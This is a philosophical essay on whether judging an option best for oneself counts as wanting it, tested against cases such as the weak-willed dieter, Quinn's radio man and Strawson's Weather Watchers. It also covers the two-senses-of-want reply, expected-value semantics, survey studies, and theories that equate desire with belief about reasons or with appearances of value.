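The principles imply that nobody intentionally does B while judging A better. The dieter seems to do just that, so at least one of the principles is probably false. Principle 1 is a comparative version of the claim that judging is enough for wanting, and Donald Davidson accepted a very similar principle. Principle 2 is hard to give up if the strength of a motive just means its power to produce action. The doughnut case therefore counts against the claim that judging is enough for wanting, as well as the claim that it is necessary, since the dieter judges the diet better but doesn't want it more.

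Davidson responded by distinguishing two judgements. The dieter judges that the diet is better *all things considered*, meaning in the light of all the reasons he has looked at. But he also makes an unqualified judgement that eating the doughnut is better, and this is the judgement that moves him. One objection in the notes is that the dieter may not agree. He might say that he thought, without any qualification, that he shouldn't eat it. If Davidson is right, the dieter is wrong about his own judgement, and the main reason to think so is that he ate the doughnut. Defenders of desire-as-belief must also attribute to the dieter a belief in favour of eating the doughnut to explain why he ate it.

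Opponents of the principles also face a difficulty, because if the dieter's desire simply overpowered his judgement, it is not clear how he differs from someone acting under compulsion, whom we wouldn't blame in the same way. They may be able to distinguish the two, for instance by asking whether he could have resisted, but that is hard to determine in cases of addiction.

Ordinary weakness of will is compatible with a modest form of the necessity claim, because the dieter presumably does see something good in the doughnut. Gary Watson's example of an exhausted mother is harder to reconcile with it. While bathing her baby, who won't stop crying, she has a momentary desire to drown him. She doesn't judge that it would be good, and the desire horrifies her. In *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good*, Hawkins considers the suggestion that the mother judges the relief she would get to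 be good. Hawkins thinks this misidentifies what tempted the mother, which was drowning the baby and not peace and quiet. Hawkins holds that something about the act still *seemed* good to the mother, but distinguishes this from believing it good.

These cases leave open whether Ana's judgement is a want, but they do mean that she could want to stay without having judged staying best for her.

### The man with the radios and the creatures who watch the weather

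Warren Quinn (1993) imagined himself in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He isn't trying to hear music or the news, and he sees nothing good in the radios being on. Quinn argued that this state gives him no reason to turn them on. Many readers also conclude that he doesn't want to turn them on. If they are right, a disposition to act isn't enough for wanting.

A defender of Michael Smith's dispositional definition can answer that Quinn has described something closer to a reflex. A man who satisfied the definition would look for batteries, ask a taller person to reach the switch and try the back door if the front was locked. It is much less clear that such a man doesn't want the radios on, even if he is as puzzled by it as we are.

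Such an urge still seems to lack something that an ordinary desire has. Hawkins says that acting on the urge feels mechanical and alien, and that the person can't see even an apparent reason for what he does. Acting on an ordinary desire makes sense to the person, and she thinks this is because the object appears good to him. If she is right, the radio case gives some support to Ana's friend, because Ana's judgement supplies a favourable view of leaving, and the radio man has no such view of radios. Wanting might then require a favourable view and a readiness to act on it, and Ana's judgement could provide both.

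Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers (1994) are a counterexample from the other direction, since they can care about the weather but are rooted to the spot and cannot act. Dispositional theorists replied that the Watchers may still be inclined to act, even if nothing could ever trigger the inclination. That may not mean anything for creatures that have no way of acting, as opposed to people who merely lack a time machine.

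English speakers readily say they want things that nobody could act to bring about. Blumberg and Hawthorne (2022), in *Desire*, list "I want it to rain tomorrow" and "I want this weekend to last forever" as perfectly acceptable sentences. A dispositional theorist who calls these wishes rather than wants is rejecting ordinary usage, and so can't also appeal to it.

The Weather Watchers also help with Ana's question, because they let us consider judgement and feeling separately from action. Suppose a Weather Watcher judges that rain would be best for it, since its roots are dry, but feels gloomy at the prospect of rain and delighted at the prospect of sun. We would naturally say that it wants sun but knows it needs rain. If so, judging something best isn't sufficient for wanting it. Someone could insist that the Weather Watcher wants rain too, but little in the description supports this apart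 from the judgement.

### Two senses of "want"

The reply that "want" has two senses seems to handle many of these cases. Heathwood introduces it with a story from Justin Gosling's *Pleasure and Desire* (1969). After a morning's work, Gosling badly wants to go out into the country. Then a note arrives from a deeply depressed friend who relies on his company, and he goes to visit with a sinking heart. He says afterwards that he didn't want to visit his friend at all. We might reply that nobody forced him, so he must have wanted to visit more than he wanted to go to the country. Both remarks seem true, but they contradict each other if "want" means the same in each.

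Derek Parfit argues that "want" has more than one sense. In his example, two friends are planning a day together, and one says, "I don't want us to do what I want us to do," because she would rather they did what the other wants. Her remark is plainly not a contradiction, but it would be if "want" had only one sense.

Gosling wanted to visit his friend in Heathwood's behavioural sense. By definition, people want in this sense to do whatever they do voluntarily. Their strongest behavioural want is for the option they would choose, and the next strongest is for the one they would choose if the first were unavailable. Gosling didn't want to go in the sense of attraction, which involves some enthusiasm for the thing. The strength of an attraction depends on how appealing the thing is, whatever the person would choose.

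The distinction predates Heathwood's names for it. Wayne Davis, in "The Two Senses of Desire" (1986), called the two kinds of desire volitive and appetitive. Volitive desires are based on reasons and influenced by value judgements, and every intention involves one. People find the objects of appetitive desires appealing and view them with pleasure. Appetitive desires influence volitive ones, but not the other way round. G. F. Schueler, in *Desire* (1995), contrasted a philosophers' sense of "desire", which covers whatever moves a person to act, with the ordinary sense, in which people do things they have no desire to do. Heathwood thinks the behavioural sense comes naturally to non-philosophers too, and he finds Davis's term "appetitive" too narrow, because people are also attracted to things like getting a job offer.

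The table applies the distinction to the cases, taking each as its author describes it.

| Person, and the thing in question | Judges it best for himself or herself? | Behavioural want? | Attraction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient who goes to the dentist anyway | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patient who stays at home | Yes | No, or a weaker one than for staying | No |
| Depressed person, about a good within reach | Yes | No | No |
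| Man who turns the trolley on himself | No | Yes | No |
| Dieter, about the doughnut | No | Yes | Yes |
| Man who turns on radios | No | Yes | No |
| Weather Watcher who longs for sun | Not stated | No | Yes |

The distinction resolves several of these cases. The patient who goes to the dentist, for example, wants to go in one sense and not in the other. It helps much less with whether judging something best is enough for wanting it. Stocker's depressed person makes the judgement but has neither kind of want, so the judgement isn't sufficient in either sense. Nor is it necessary in either sense, because the dieter has both kinds of want for a doughnut that he judges bad for him.

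In the case of the radio man, the distinction between "behavioural want" and "attraction" comes closer to renaming the problem. Those who thought he wanted to turn on radios meant that he was disposed to do it, while those who denied it meant that he had no warm feeling towards doing it. Labelling these two senses of wanting doesn't settle which of them a theory of desire should be about, and Smith and Strawson can still disagree about that.

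Heathwood answers the charge that the distinction is only verbal by saying that he needs it to explain who benefits from what. The radio man gains nothing by turning on a radio, and Lois isn't much better off for acquiring a strong behavioural want that no dinosaur eat her. An ordinary desire-satisfaction theory would count both as benefits, but Heathwood's version doesn't. He is less committed to there being two separate states. Hume's remarks suggest one state with two magnitudes, its influence on the will and its violence, and Heathwood thinks he could say all he needs to in those terms.

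Ayars argues in *Attraction, Aversion, and Meaning in Life* that desire comes in two kinds, attraction and aversion, and that activity driven by aversion doesn't contribute to a good life in the way that activity driven by attraction does. Ana may feel no attraction to the other hospital but a strong aversion to her own. Then "I have never wanted to leave" is true in the sense that leaving never appealed to her, but misleading if it suggests that she was content to stay.

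If Davis is right, Ana's judgement most plausibly influences a volitive desire, since those are the desires that value judgements influence. But what influences a desire is normally distinct from the desire itself. The two-senses reply allows Ana's friend to be right that she wants to leave and Ana to be right that she doesn't, but it gives neither of them a reason to say that the judgement is itself a want.

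### "I don't want to, but I will"

Someone with a tax return to finish can say both "I want to work on my taxes tonight" and "I don't want to, but I will" on the same night. On the two-senses view, she is reporting a behavioural want with the first sentence and a lack of attraction with the second.

Linguists and philosophers of language have another explanation, on which "want" keeps one meaning and the context supplies something extra. Suppose all your friends are at a party but you are eager to stay at home and finish a paper. If someone asks whether you want to go, you can say "I do and I don't." Blumberg and Hawthorne note that you can also say that *part* of you wants to go, or that you want to *in one way*. Your answer plausibly shifts between two rankings of your options, one based on seeing your friends and the other on finishing the paper. The taxes example could work the same way,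 with the speaker wanting to do them in light of the fine but not in light of the evening ahead of her.

A precise theory of this kind starts from expected value. On Dmitry Levinson's account (2003), "S wants *p*" is true just when the expected value of *p* for S is greater than that of not-*p*. To find the expected value of *p*, one takes each way things might turn out, multiplies its value for S by how likely S thinks it is if *p* is true, and adds up the results:

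EV(*p*) = Σ value(*w*) × probability(*w* given *p*)

where *w* ranges over the possible outcomes.

Blumberg and Hawthorne test the theory on Bill, whose brother has bet the family fortune on three fair coins. If all three land heads, the fortune doubles. If the first lands heads and at least one of the others lands tails, the family loses everything. If the first lands tails, nothing happens. Let doubling be worth 1000 to Bill, losing everything −1000, and no change 0.

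If the first coin lands tails, the value is 0. If it lands heads, the other two have a one in four chance of also landing heads, so the expected value is ¼ × 1000 + ¾ × (−1000) = −500. Bill therefore wants the first coin to land tails. He also wants all three coins to land heads, because that is worth 1000 to him and not getting three heads has an expected value of about −429. Each of these claims about what Bill wants sounds right by itself, but asserting them together sounds incoherent, and Levinson's theory doesn't explain why.

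Bill cares only about the money, so his preferences are the same in both sentences. Blumberg and Hawthorne propose that hearers evaluate each sentence against a different set of alternatives and that no single set makes both true. If they are right, what we can truly say a person wants depends partly on which alternatives we have in mind, even when nothing in the person changes.

Levinson's theory gives Ana's friend less support than it first seems to, because Ana's values represent everything she cares about, which may include the hospital's payroll. If they measured only her own good, judging leaving better for her than staying would be enough to make "Ana wants to leave" true. There are other obstacles. In the abstract of *What it means to want*, Phillips-Brown (2019) gives the example of wanting to stay at home, because it would be nice, while believing that it would ruin your career.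 He says that this defeats his own decision-theoretic account of wanting as well as the standard ones. He proposes instead that you want to stay at home *considering* its benefits and ignoring what it would do to your career.

Blumberg and Hawthorne report that a later version of Phillips-Brown's account also requires the expected value to exceed a threshold that the context sets. This fits Ana's denial fairly well. Leaving could be the best option available to her and still fall below the threshold, so she could judge it best for her and still truly say that she doesn't want to do it.

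### What people say when researchers ask

Philosophers usually test claims about ordinary words on themselves and their colleagues, but some have used surveys, and weakness of will was an early subject. Richard Holton had claimed that ordinary people use the phrase to mean giving up a resolution too readily, and that it is philosophers who use it to mean acting against one's best judgement. Alfred Mele asked students what the phrase meant. About 15% mentioned doing something one knew or believed one shouldn't, and only one student mentioned doing something one had decided not to do.

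May and Holton (2010), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, gave little weight to such definitions, because people tend to be better at applying a concept to a case than at stating the principle behind it. Mele had also described a smoker, Joe, who judges that he should quit but never decides to. Eighty per cent of students agreed that Joe displayed some weakness of will, but when the statement was that he displayed none, only 58% disagreed. Neither figure is very reliable, because the answers depended so much on the wording.

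In their first experiment, 97 people each read one of four stories. Newman judges that he should diet and resolves to do so, but eats doughnuts. Christabel, a Victorian lady, judges that an affair isn't her best option but plans one and goes through with it. Rocky thinks it best not to play football, decides to play anyway, then loses his nerve and doesn't play. Kima thinks it best to have an affair, plans one and begins it. Participants rated their agreement that the character displayed weakness of will, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A second experiment tested the same four combinations of judgement, decision and action with 274 students, using stories about a man named Carl and a skydiving trip.

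| What the character acts against | First experiment, mean | Skydiving experiment, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement and resolution | 5.57 | 4.01 |
| Judgement only | 4.29 | 3.00 |
| Resolution only | 4.19 | 3.54 |
| Neither | 3.08 | 2.00 |

In both experiments, each kind of violation raised the ratings, but neither alone produced clear agreement. May and Holton conclude that weakness of will is a cluster concept, with typical features but no strict definition. In a third experiment, 117 students read about Phil, who gives up an evening of reading to go out with friends. They agreed more strongly that he was weak-willed when the friends were going to pick fights with immigrant children (means of 5.52 and 5.73) than when they were going to have pizza and watch a film (4.89 and 5.23). The effect only just reached statistical significance. If it is real, disapproval affects what people say about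 someone's will, and it might also affect what they say about someone's wants.

None of the questions was about wanting. Participants had no difficulty with a story in which a man eats what he thinks he shouldn't, but the story stated this as fact, so they had no chance to reject it as impossible. A more direct test would be to describe someone like Ana, who has implicitly judged that leaving is best for her, and ask participants whether she wants to leave. Varying whether she feels anything at the prospect, and whether she would apply for another job, would show which of these affects people's use of "wants".

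Philosophers dispute whether weakness of will is irrational, and Messerli, Fink and Reuter have since surveyed people on the question. If it is irrational to judge one thing best and want another more, then people must be able to do so, so judging something best is not the same as wanting it most. But the irrationality could also be a conflict between two judgements, as Davidson thought.

Surveys about companies test the word "want" more directly. Knobe and Prinz, in *Intuitions about consciousness* (2008), asked people how natural various sentences about a corporation sounded. According to the table that Sytsma and Machery reproduce, "Acme Corp. wants to change its corporate image" averaged 6.3, close to the 6.6 for sentences about what Acme believes and intends. Sentences attributing feelings or experiences averaged between 2.1 and 4.7. Scientific American reports that people rejected a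 sentence saying Acme was experiencing a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising. Respondents apparently accepted that a company can want things, but not that it can feel drawn to them.

Mind Hacks' *Intuitions about phenomenal consciousness* (2008) describes a similar study by Bryce Huebner about a robot that acted exactly like a human being. People were willing to say that the robot believed triangles have three sides, but not that "it feels happy when it gets what it wants." They may have been rejecting only the happiness, since the sentence presupposes that the robot wants things.

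These results suggest that people outside philosophy also use "want" in the behavioural sense. A company that wants a new image has presumably concluded that one would be good for it and is preparing to get one, which is roughly what Ana's friend believes about Ana. But later, more rigorous studies have not reproduced the contrast between the two groups of sentences. Sytsma and Machery also suggest that people may not attribute feelings to companies because companies function and behave so differently from individuals. If so, the contrast would be a poor guide to how people separate wanting from feeling.

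*The Group Knobe Effect* found that people attribute intentions to groups themselves, not just to their members. This makes it less likely that "Acme intends" is only shorthand for what its directors intend, and perhaps less likely that "Acme wants" is only shorthand for what they want. Even so, people may say a company wants something the way they say a plant wants water, without believing that it has a mind.

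How much these cases and surveys matter depends on what a theory of desire is for. If the theory is meant to capture the ordinary concept, how people use the word is evidence that can count against it. Holton, for instance, accepted that his and May's results refuted his earlier claim about weakness of will. Hawkins aims to describe a familiar class of mental states and is content for others to use "desire" more widely, so a survey about the word would affect how she states her thesis but not whether it is true. Timothy Schroeder, who thinks that desire is whatever drives reward-based learning, could keep his theory whatever people said about Acme. If most people said that Ana wants to leave, we would have evidence that she is misusing the word when she denies it, but we would still not know whether she has a want in addition to the judgement.

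## Arguments that wanting is a way of judging or seeing something as good

The dental patient and the depressed person seem to judge something best for themselves without wanting it. But some philosophers hold that wanting is itself a favourable judgement, or something close to one. Lauria and Deonna trace this tradition back at least to Aristotle. On this view, to want to swim in a river is to represent the swim as good in some way.

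### Making sense of one's own actions

*Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity* (McCormack 2023) reconstructs the main argument that wanting something involves judging or seeing it as good. The argument begins with an action that makes no sense to the person doing it. In Quinn's example, a man turns on every radio he sees. Suppose he now wants to turn one on because the smooth motion of the dial strikes him as satisfying. He might behave exactly as before, but he could now say what he sees in doing it. Defenders of the view infer that a desire, unlike a bare disposition, presents its object as good or as something there is reason to do.

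Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, rejects this conclusion but explains why people find it tempting. A man's desire to know the time and his belief that looking at his watch will tell him explain why he looks. But what he wants is only that he know the time, and that alone does not count in favour of looking at his watch. If he were averse to knowing the time, the same belief would lead him to ignore the watch. Someone who acts for a reason, however, responds to something that counts in favour of the act. Donald Davidson held that the desire supplies this. He took the natural expression of a cook's desire to improve the taste of a stew to be "It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew." If the cook also believes that sage will improve the taste, he can conclude that adding sage is desirable.

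A favourable view of something need not be a desire for it, even if every desire includes such a view. The cook might think that sage would be an improvement but not want to bother adding it. So this argument doesn't give Ana's friend the reason the friend needs to think that judging is enough for wanting.

Velleman also points out that a young child wants things long before it has the concept of desirability. Adults presumably teach the concept by disciplining desires that the child already has. Davidson could reply that the evaluation merely expresses the desire, so the child needn't grasp it. But the argument was that acting for a reason requires grasping something in the act's favour, and a child who doesn't grasp the evaluation may not do that. Alex Gregory responds that desires are beliefs and that very simple minds have something slightly different. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie compare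 desires to perceptions, which may demand less of a child.

### Desires as beliefs about reasons

In *Desire as Belief* (2021), Gregory argues that to desire something is to believe that one has a reason to bring it about. He compares desire with disbelief, according to Michael Milona's review in *Mind*. Disbelieving that it is raining seems to be just believing that it is not raining, with no special attitude of disbelief involved. Gregory thinks that wanting, too, is ordinary belief with a particular content. The belief can be true or false, and it also disposes the person to act on the reason, which makes it a "besire", a state that is both a belief and a desire.

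The belief has to be about the believer's own reasons. If a man judges that his friend has most reason to call her mother, that judgement alone does not dispose him to do anything. He would have a relevant desire only if he also thought that he himself had a reason, perhaps to remind her.

Gregory's argument from motivation goes roughly as follows:

1. Only desires motivate. Whenever someone acts, a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it explain why.
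2. Beliefs about one's own reasons can motivate.
3. So these beliefs are desires.

Gregory supports the first premise by pointing out that we can explain any action by what the agent wants and what she thinks will achieve it. If someone does twenty jumping jacks, we infer that she wants to achieve something and thinks jumping jacks will achieve it. He supports the second by pointing out that people constantly explain their actions by citing what they thought they had reason to do. Humeans usually accept the first premise and reject the second, while McDowell and Scanlon do the reverse. In a blog post also called *Desire as Belief*, Gregory (2022) says one attraction of his view is that he can accept both.

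The premises do not quite establish that desires are ordinary beliefs. Noncognitivists use similar premises to argue that judgements about reasons and values are desires, or something like them. But they must say this of every such judgement, including the judgement that Caesar ought to have crossed the Rubicon, which moves nobody today. Gregory's version fits better with the claim that only beliefs about one's own reasons motivate.

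Gregory's other argument is about rationality. If Linda believes she has a reason to visit her father, rationality favours her visiting him, though she may have better reasons to do something else. Wanting seems to have the same effect. Vernon wants a milkshake and Jordan doesn't. Although they would enjoy one equally, rationality favours Vernon's getting one. Gregory thinks the best explanation is that Vernon's want is a belief about his reasons. If it were only a disposition to behave, it would explain why he buys the milkshake but not why buying it is rational.

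Milona thinks Gregory's view ties rational action too closely to desire. Someone might strongly want to buy a latte and only weakly want to spend the money on food for a homeless person. For Gregory, the strength of a desire depends on how weighty the person believes the reason to be, so buying the latte seems rational, other things being equal. Gregory could reply that it is rational, given what this person believes. They would then disagree about whether someone can strongly want something without believing she has a weighty reason for it, and the argument from rationality doesn't settle that.

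On this theory, a desire to leave is a belief that one has a reason to leave. Ana's judgement that leaving would be best for her has slightly different content, so it isn't itself a desire to leave. Most people who judge that something would be best for them also think they have a reason to do it, and if Ana implicitly thinks so too, she wants to leave. But someone such as an extreme ascetic might think that her own interest gives her no reasons at all, and she would then judge things best for herself without wanting them.

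### Gregory's answers to objections

Gregory imagines a woman who admits that she has good reasons to give to charity but adds, "I don't want to." She seems to be saying that she has the belief but not the desire. Gregory answers that "I don't want to" can mean "I want not to", much as "I don't think he's coming" usually means that the speaker thinks he isn't. She would then be reporting a reason to give and a reason not to, and so two conflicting desires.

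This answer carries over to Ana fairly well. When she says that she has never wanted to leave, she may mean that she has always wanted to stay, and she could want both. But the answer doesn't work if she says that she has no particular wish to stay either. Gregory also notes that people often don't mention obvious desires. For example, someone may say he has no desire to get out of bed when everybody knows he has plenty of reasons to get up. That can't explain Ana's denial, because a want she has never noticed is not obvious to her.

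Milona offers a case that is harder for Gregory's theory to explain. Someone asks Kunal whether he wants to help at a soup kitchen. He says that he is exhausted and doesn't much want to, but thinks he has most reason to help, so they should go. Kunal doesn't deny that he has some desire to help, but he says that his judgement is what mainly moves him. If the kitchen closed early, he might tell his partner that he had wanted to go, which favours Gregory. Milona suggests that "want" has a broader sense in that remark. Gregory's theory is simpler because it needs no second sense of the word, but it is not clear how much simplicity should count against what Kunal says about himself.

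Gregory answers the objection that thirst is a desire but not a belief by identifying thirst with a bodily feeling. The desire is taking that feeling as a reason to drink, which people normally do, but the feeling could occur without the desire. Similarly, Ana's headaches and tiredness would not be wants until she took them as reasons to leave, though she could presumably do that without putting it into words.

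Milona doubts that this works for every inclination. In his example, someone who has been working in the hot sun feels strongly inclined to drink from a vat of red paint, because its colour and creamy texture remind her of a strawberry smoothie. She knows that it would taste awful and is convinced that she has no reason to drink it. Yet the paint *looks* delicious to her, so her inclination is more than a bodily feeling. Gregory could say that she also believes she has a reason to drink it, just as an ascetic might believe that one particular pleasure gives him a reason while denying that pleasure in general does. But her beliefs would flatly contradict each other, because they don't differ in generality as the ascetic's do. Milona is inclined to say that she has a desire that isn't a belief. If he is right, someone can want something without believing that she has a reason for it, though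 having such a belief could still be sufficient for wanting.

Animals are a problem for the view that desires are beliefs about reasons, because a dog appears to want its dinner without having such beliefs. Gregory replies that a state counts as a belief about reasons because of its role. Such a belief responds to beliefs about what is good and to reasoning about means, and it produces motivation and further beliefs about reasons. Human desires have this role. Many animals have states that only approximate it, so they have something like desires.

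Most people will find that hard to accept, because a dog waiting by its bowl seems as clear a case of wanting as there is. Daniel Friedrich, a contributor to Lauria and Deonna's collection, objects that believing there are reasons for people to desire something requires some understanding of people as agents who can respond to reasons. Infants don't seem to have this understanding, but they clearly want things.

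However, this answer helps Ana's friend more than Gregory's others do, because a belief can play the role he describes without the person stating or noticing it. Ana's judgement could be a belief about reasons, and therefore a want, if it would lead her to see a reason to answer an advertisement and would weaken if she learned that the other hospital was worse. If it is only a running estimate of reward, it is closer to what Gregory thinks animals have.

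Gregory can also accommodate weakness of will. He holds that a belief about one's reasons disposes one to be motivated but may fail to motivate. A soldier can judge that he has most reason to charge the enemy lines and feel no motivation to do it. Gregory argues that the strength of a desire can also differ from the strength of the motivation. So he can say that the dieter wants to keep to his diet more than he wants the doughnut, even though he is more motivated to eat the doughnut. On this view, Ana could want to leave even if she never applied for another job. This makes the theory harder to test. If Ana's behaviour, feelings and testimony could all fail to reveal the want, the only evidence left would be her belief, and whether that belief is a want is the point in dispute.

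### Desires as appearances of value

Stampe and Oddie defend the view that a desire is an experience in which something seems good, whether or not one believes it is. Grzankowski (2021), in *A puzzle for evaluation theories of desire*, treats this and the belief view as the two main varieties of the theory that desires are evaluations. On Stampe and Oddie's view, when you want a cup of coffee, drinking it seems delicious and reviving, and this experience is as immediate and vivid as seeing a cup. Defenders add that wanting coffee entitles you to judge that you have a reason to drink some, just as seeing a cup entitles you to judge, without inference, that there is one in front of you. Archer, in *Do Desires Provide Reasons?*, argues against this comparison, in which perceptions give reasons by representing something as true and desires give reasons by representing something as good.

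The view easily accounts for the paint drinker. A stick half under water looks bent even to people who know it is straight, and they are not being incoherent. Similarly, the paint can seem good to drink to someone who knows it isn't.

Gregory objects that appearances don't respond to evidence, whereas desires often do. If you want a coffee and then remember that it would be your third before noon and would make you feel sick, your desire may well disappear. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal after you have measured them. Beliefs can affect how things look, but this isn't a response to reasons. Telling a walker that there are snakes about may make vines look like snakes to her, but as Gregory says, telling her that there are *no* snakes about might have the same effect.

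McCormack replies that Gregory overestimates how well desires respond to evidence. We expect people to give up a belief as soon as they have strong evidence against it, but we don't expect them to stop wanting a third coffee the moment they learn it will make them feel unwell. If desires were beliefs, we would be systematically mistaken in treating the two so differently. Gregory thinks beliefs about reasons and values are more prone to irrationality than other beliefs. McCormack doubts that this is enough to explain the difference, but accepts that it is a difference of degree, since people sometimes keep beliefs despite evidence against them too.

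McCormack also explains how an appearance could respond to reasons. Nobody can want coffee without some idea of what coffee is like, so a desire depends on earlier beliefs, perceptions and imaginings about its object. New evidence can change these, and what seems good may change with them. For example, coffee might appeal to you until you remember that you have just brushed your teeth and imagine its taste mixed with mint.

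Ordinary perception can change in a similar way. Giulia is walking in a forest where the saplings have round leaves and the mature trees have long ones, and she sees two kinds of tree. Valentina explains that they are all eucalypts of one species, whose leaves change shape as the tree grows. Giulia comes to see the saplings as young versions of the big trees. Valentina changed what Giulia sees by telling her something relevant, whereas the talk of snakes did not affect the walker in that way.

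To explain why other desires persist, McCormack proposes that desires come from an emotional capacity for detecting value, and that people use this capacity in ways that depend to varying degrees on their other mental states. This could explain both the desires that give way to evidence and those that persist, but it would be more convincing if it also predicted which are which.

Gregory also objects that we can criticise desires as irrational, but not appearances. McCormack suggests that a desire is irrational when a belief based on it would make the person's mental states incoherent. But if someone knows that a stick is straight, believing that it is bent because it looks bent would also make her mental states incoherent, and nobody thinks it irrational for her to see the stick that way.

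If desires are appearances of value, Ana's judgement is probably not a want. It could be one of the beliefs a want depends on, so it might one day make leaving seem attractive to her, but until then she would have the judgement without the desire. In *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons and the Guise of the Good*, McCormack starts from the observation that someone who desires a thing often seems to know immediately that there is a reason to bring it about. Ana doesn't seem to know anything like that about leaving. But this is only what often happens, so it doesn't rule out a desire she doesn't yet feel.

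### Whether a desire can be accurate

Hazlett (2024), in *The epistemology of desire and the problem of nihilism*, argues that goodness is related to desire as truth is to belief, so a desire is accurate only if its object is good. He concludes that a desire can amount to knowledge and can also be irrational, which Humeans deny. He doesn't present this as a theory of what desire is, and he distinguishes deliberating about what to want from deliberating about what to believe is good.

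Gregory (2026), reviewing Hazlett's book, explains the problem in its title. If nihilism were true and nothing were good, all our desires would be irrational. But some of them would still seem all right to have. A nihilist who fancies a cup of tea doesn't appear to be making a mistake. Hazlett's last chapter, on desiring what is neither good nor bad, argues that a weak form of incoherence is rationally permissible. Friedrich would say that there is nothing to defend, because desires have no built-in standard to fall short of. He points out that someone may want flowers on her grave even though they wouldn't make her any better off.

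One could use Hazlett's thesis to argue that Ana's judgement is not a desire. Suppose that leaving is best for her but bad on the whole, because nobody else can run the payroll. Her judgement is then true. But a desire to leave would be inaccurate if accuracy requires that its object be good on the whole, and one state can't be both accurate and inaccurate in the same respect. The argument fails if a desire is accurate whenever its object is good for the person who has it, so we would first need to know which kind of goodness matters. It probably isn't goodness for the person who has the desire, since people can want a stranger rescued from a flood without benefiting from it.

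### Velleman on what desire aims at

David Lewis used a proof in decision theory to argue against equating desire with belief in goodness. Velleman's objection is about how the mind regulates its attitudes. To believe something is to regard it as true, but we also regard things as true, in a sense, when we assume them for the sake of argument or fantasise about them. We keep an assumption while it helps the argument and a fantasy while it excites us, but we keep a belief only until the evidence is against it, and in that sense belief aims at the truth.

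Wanting, wishing and hoping are all ways of regarding something as to be brought about. Velleman thinks that desire differs from the other two by keeping track of what is attainable, not of what really ought to be brought about, as it would if it aimed at the good. A person can wish for something impossible, or hope for something that she thinks has already happened, but she can't desire either. He concludes that a desire isn't a judgement of value, just as a fantasy isn't a judgement of fact. He compares desire to a wish-list that somebody writes for fun after buying a lottery ticket, which lists things to buy but gives no grounds for buying them.

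Velleman also appeals to perverse desires. Nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am", because it is obviously false. But people in a self-destructive mood can want things they think of as harmful. In *Paradise Lost*, Satan says, "Evil be thou my Good." Anscombe suggested that Satan might see something good in evil, such as the freedom of a will that refuses to submit. Velleman replies that this would make him a lover of the good and "a rather sappy Satan".

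Gregory prefers to speak of reasons instead of goodness partly because of Satan, who presumably thinks he has reasons to be evil. Speaking of reasons also helps with Velleman's example of a man in despair who smashes crockery because doing so is worthless, since Velleman himself says the man acts for a reason. But it doesn't answer the argument about aims, because beliefs about reasons aim at the truth like any other beliefs.

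Velleman says that only loyalty to the theory would tempt anyone to think that desire tracks what ought to be brought about. Gregory's coffee drinker is some evidence to the contrary, since she stops wanting a third cup when she realises that it would be bad for her. Velleman could answer that she wanted a coffee she would enjoy and has learned that she can't have one. Both explanations fit the case, so to choose between them we would need an example of a desire that fades when its object turns out to be bad, even though the person can still get everything she wanted from it.

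If Velleman is right, Ana's judgement is not a desire to leave. Suppose she learned that her contract bound her to the hospital for ten more years. She could still be right that leaving now would be best for her, so the news should not change her judgement. On Velleman's account, however, any desire to leave now would become a mere wish. One weakness of this account is that people readily say they want this weekend to last forever. If such wants are genuine, Velleman has not found what distinguishes desiring from wishing, though his argument from perverse desires would be unaffected.

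Velleman also explains why it is so natural to say that we regard what we want as good. Sometimes "regarding as good" only describes an attitude from the outside. A man can find his dinner indigestible without having any attitude to it, because he may just have a cramp, and he can treat someone like dirt without making any judgement about dirt. Similarly, an observer who says that Ana's mind treats leaving as best for her may mean only that she is disposed towards leaving in a way that would be appropriate if it *were* best for her. In that case she may well want to leave, but there is no judgement that her want could be identical with.

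### Wanting without valuing

Döring and Eker argue that "we need not value what we want", as their chapter's subtitle puts it. Friedrich reports and answers two of their arguments. Döring and Eker first argue that a desire can make sense of an action even if the person doesn't consciously experience the thing's appeal when the desire moves her. For example, a man may stop to buy his daughter a birthday present while thinking about football. They infer that such experience isn't essential to a desire's power to make sense of actions. They also argue that because a person need not endorse the way a thing appeals to her, its appeal can't be what makes acting on the desire rational.

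Friedrich accepts that the man need not be feeling anything at the time. But he thinks the desire makes sense of the man's action only because it has the right links to conscious episodes in which the man sees giving the present in a certain light. On endorsement, he thinks Döring and Eker confuse making minimal sense of an action with making sense of it by a more demanding standard. The paint drinker's inclination would make her behaviour understandable even though she rejects the inclination.

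Friedrich's view is a problem for Ana's friend, because we don't know that Ana has ever had an episode in which leaving appealed to her. She may have had one and not recognised it, for example if her mood lifted when a colleague resigned. The friend also has to attribute to her an evaluation that she disowns. Friedrich counts that against any theory, and thinks we should prefer one that avoids it, other things being equal. On Döring and Eker's view, Ana can want to leave without valuing it, so her denial that she sees anything good in leaving wouldn't settle whether she wants to. It is still unclear how a disposition by itself could make sense of an action, or how an experience that someone isn't having could.

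### Wanting as lacking what one needs

In *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting*, Hunter holds that to want something is to lack it and need it, and that what a thing needs depends on what being a good thing of its kind requires. This connects wanting with the good without requiring the wanter to judge or see anything as good. A thirsty geranium wants water and a dry gear wants oil, in the same sense as in a dictionary's example, "the motor wants a tune-up." People's wants are much more complicated because people are human beings, parents, teachers and cyclists, among other things, but Hunter thinks wanting is the same condition in them as in the geranium.

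That condition isn't mental. A woman who is short of protein wants protein, even if she doesn't know that she wants it and isn't disposed to get any. According to Hunter, she eats a steak because she knows, or at least believes, that she wants protein. Knowing that she wants something doesn't always lead a person to pursue it. A football coach who knows that she wants more training, because a good coach would have it, might decide to give up coaching instead.

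If Ana needs to leave to be healthy, then on this view she wants to leave, whatever she judges. Her friend is right that she wants to leave and hasn't noticed, but wrong to think that this depends on her judgement. The judgement is at most a belief about what she needs. If that belief is mistaken because a different desk would cure her headaches, she may not want to leave, even if she hands in her notice.

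The obvious objection is that people want things they don't need, such as ice cream, and don't always want things they do need, such as exercise. Hunter answers that everybody needs a little joy at times, and that someone who says he doesn't want to exercise may mean he wishes he didn't need to. His treatment of mistakes is less convincing. A woman carries a new computer to the shop counter, unaware that her wife has already bought her one. Hunter says she only *thinks* she wants a computer, and that this belief is enough to explain her action. Most people would say she did want it and turned out not to need it.

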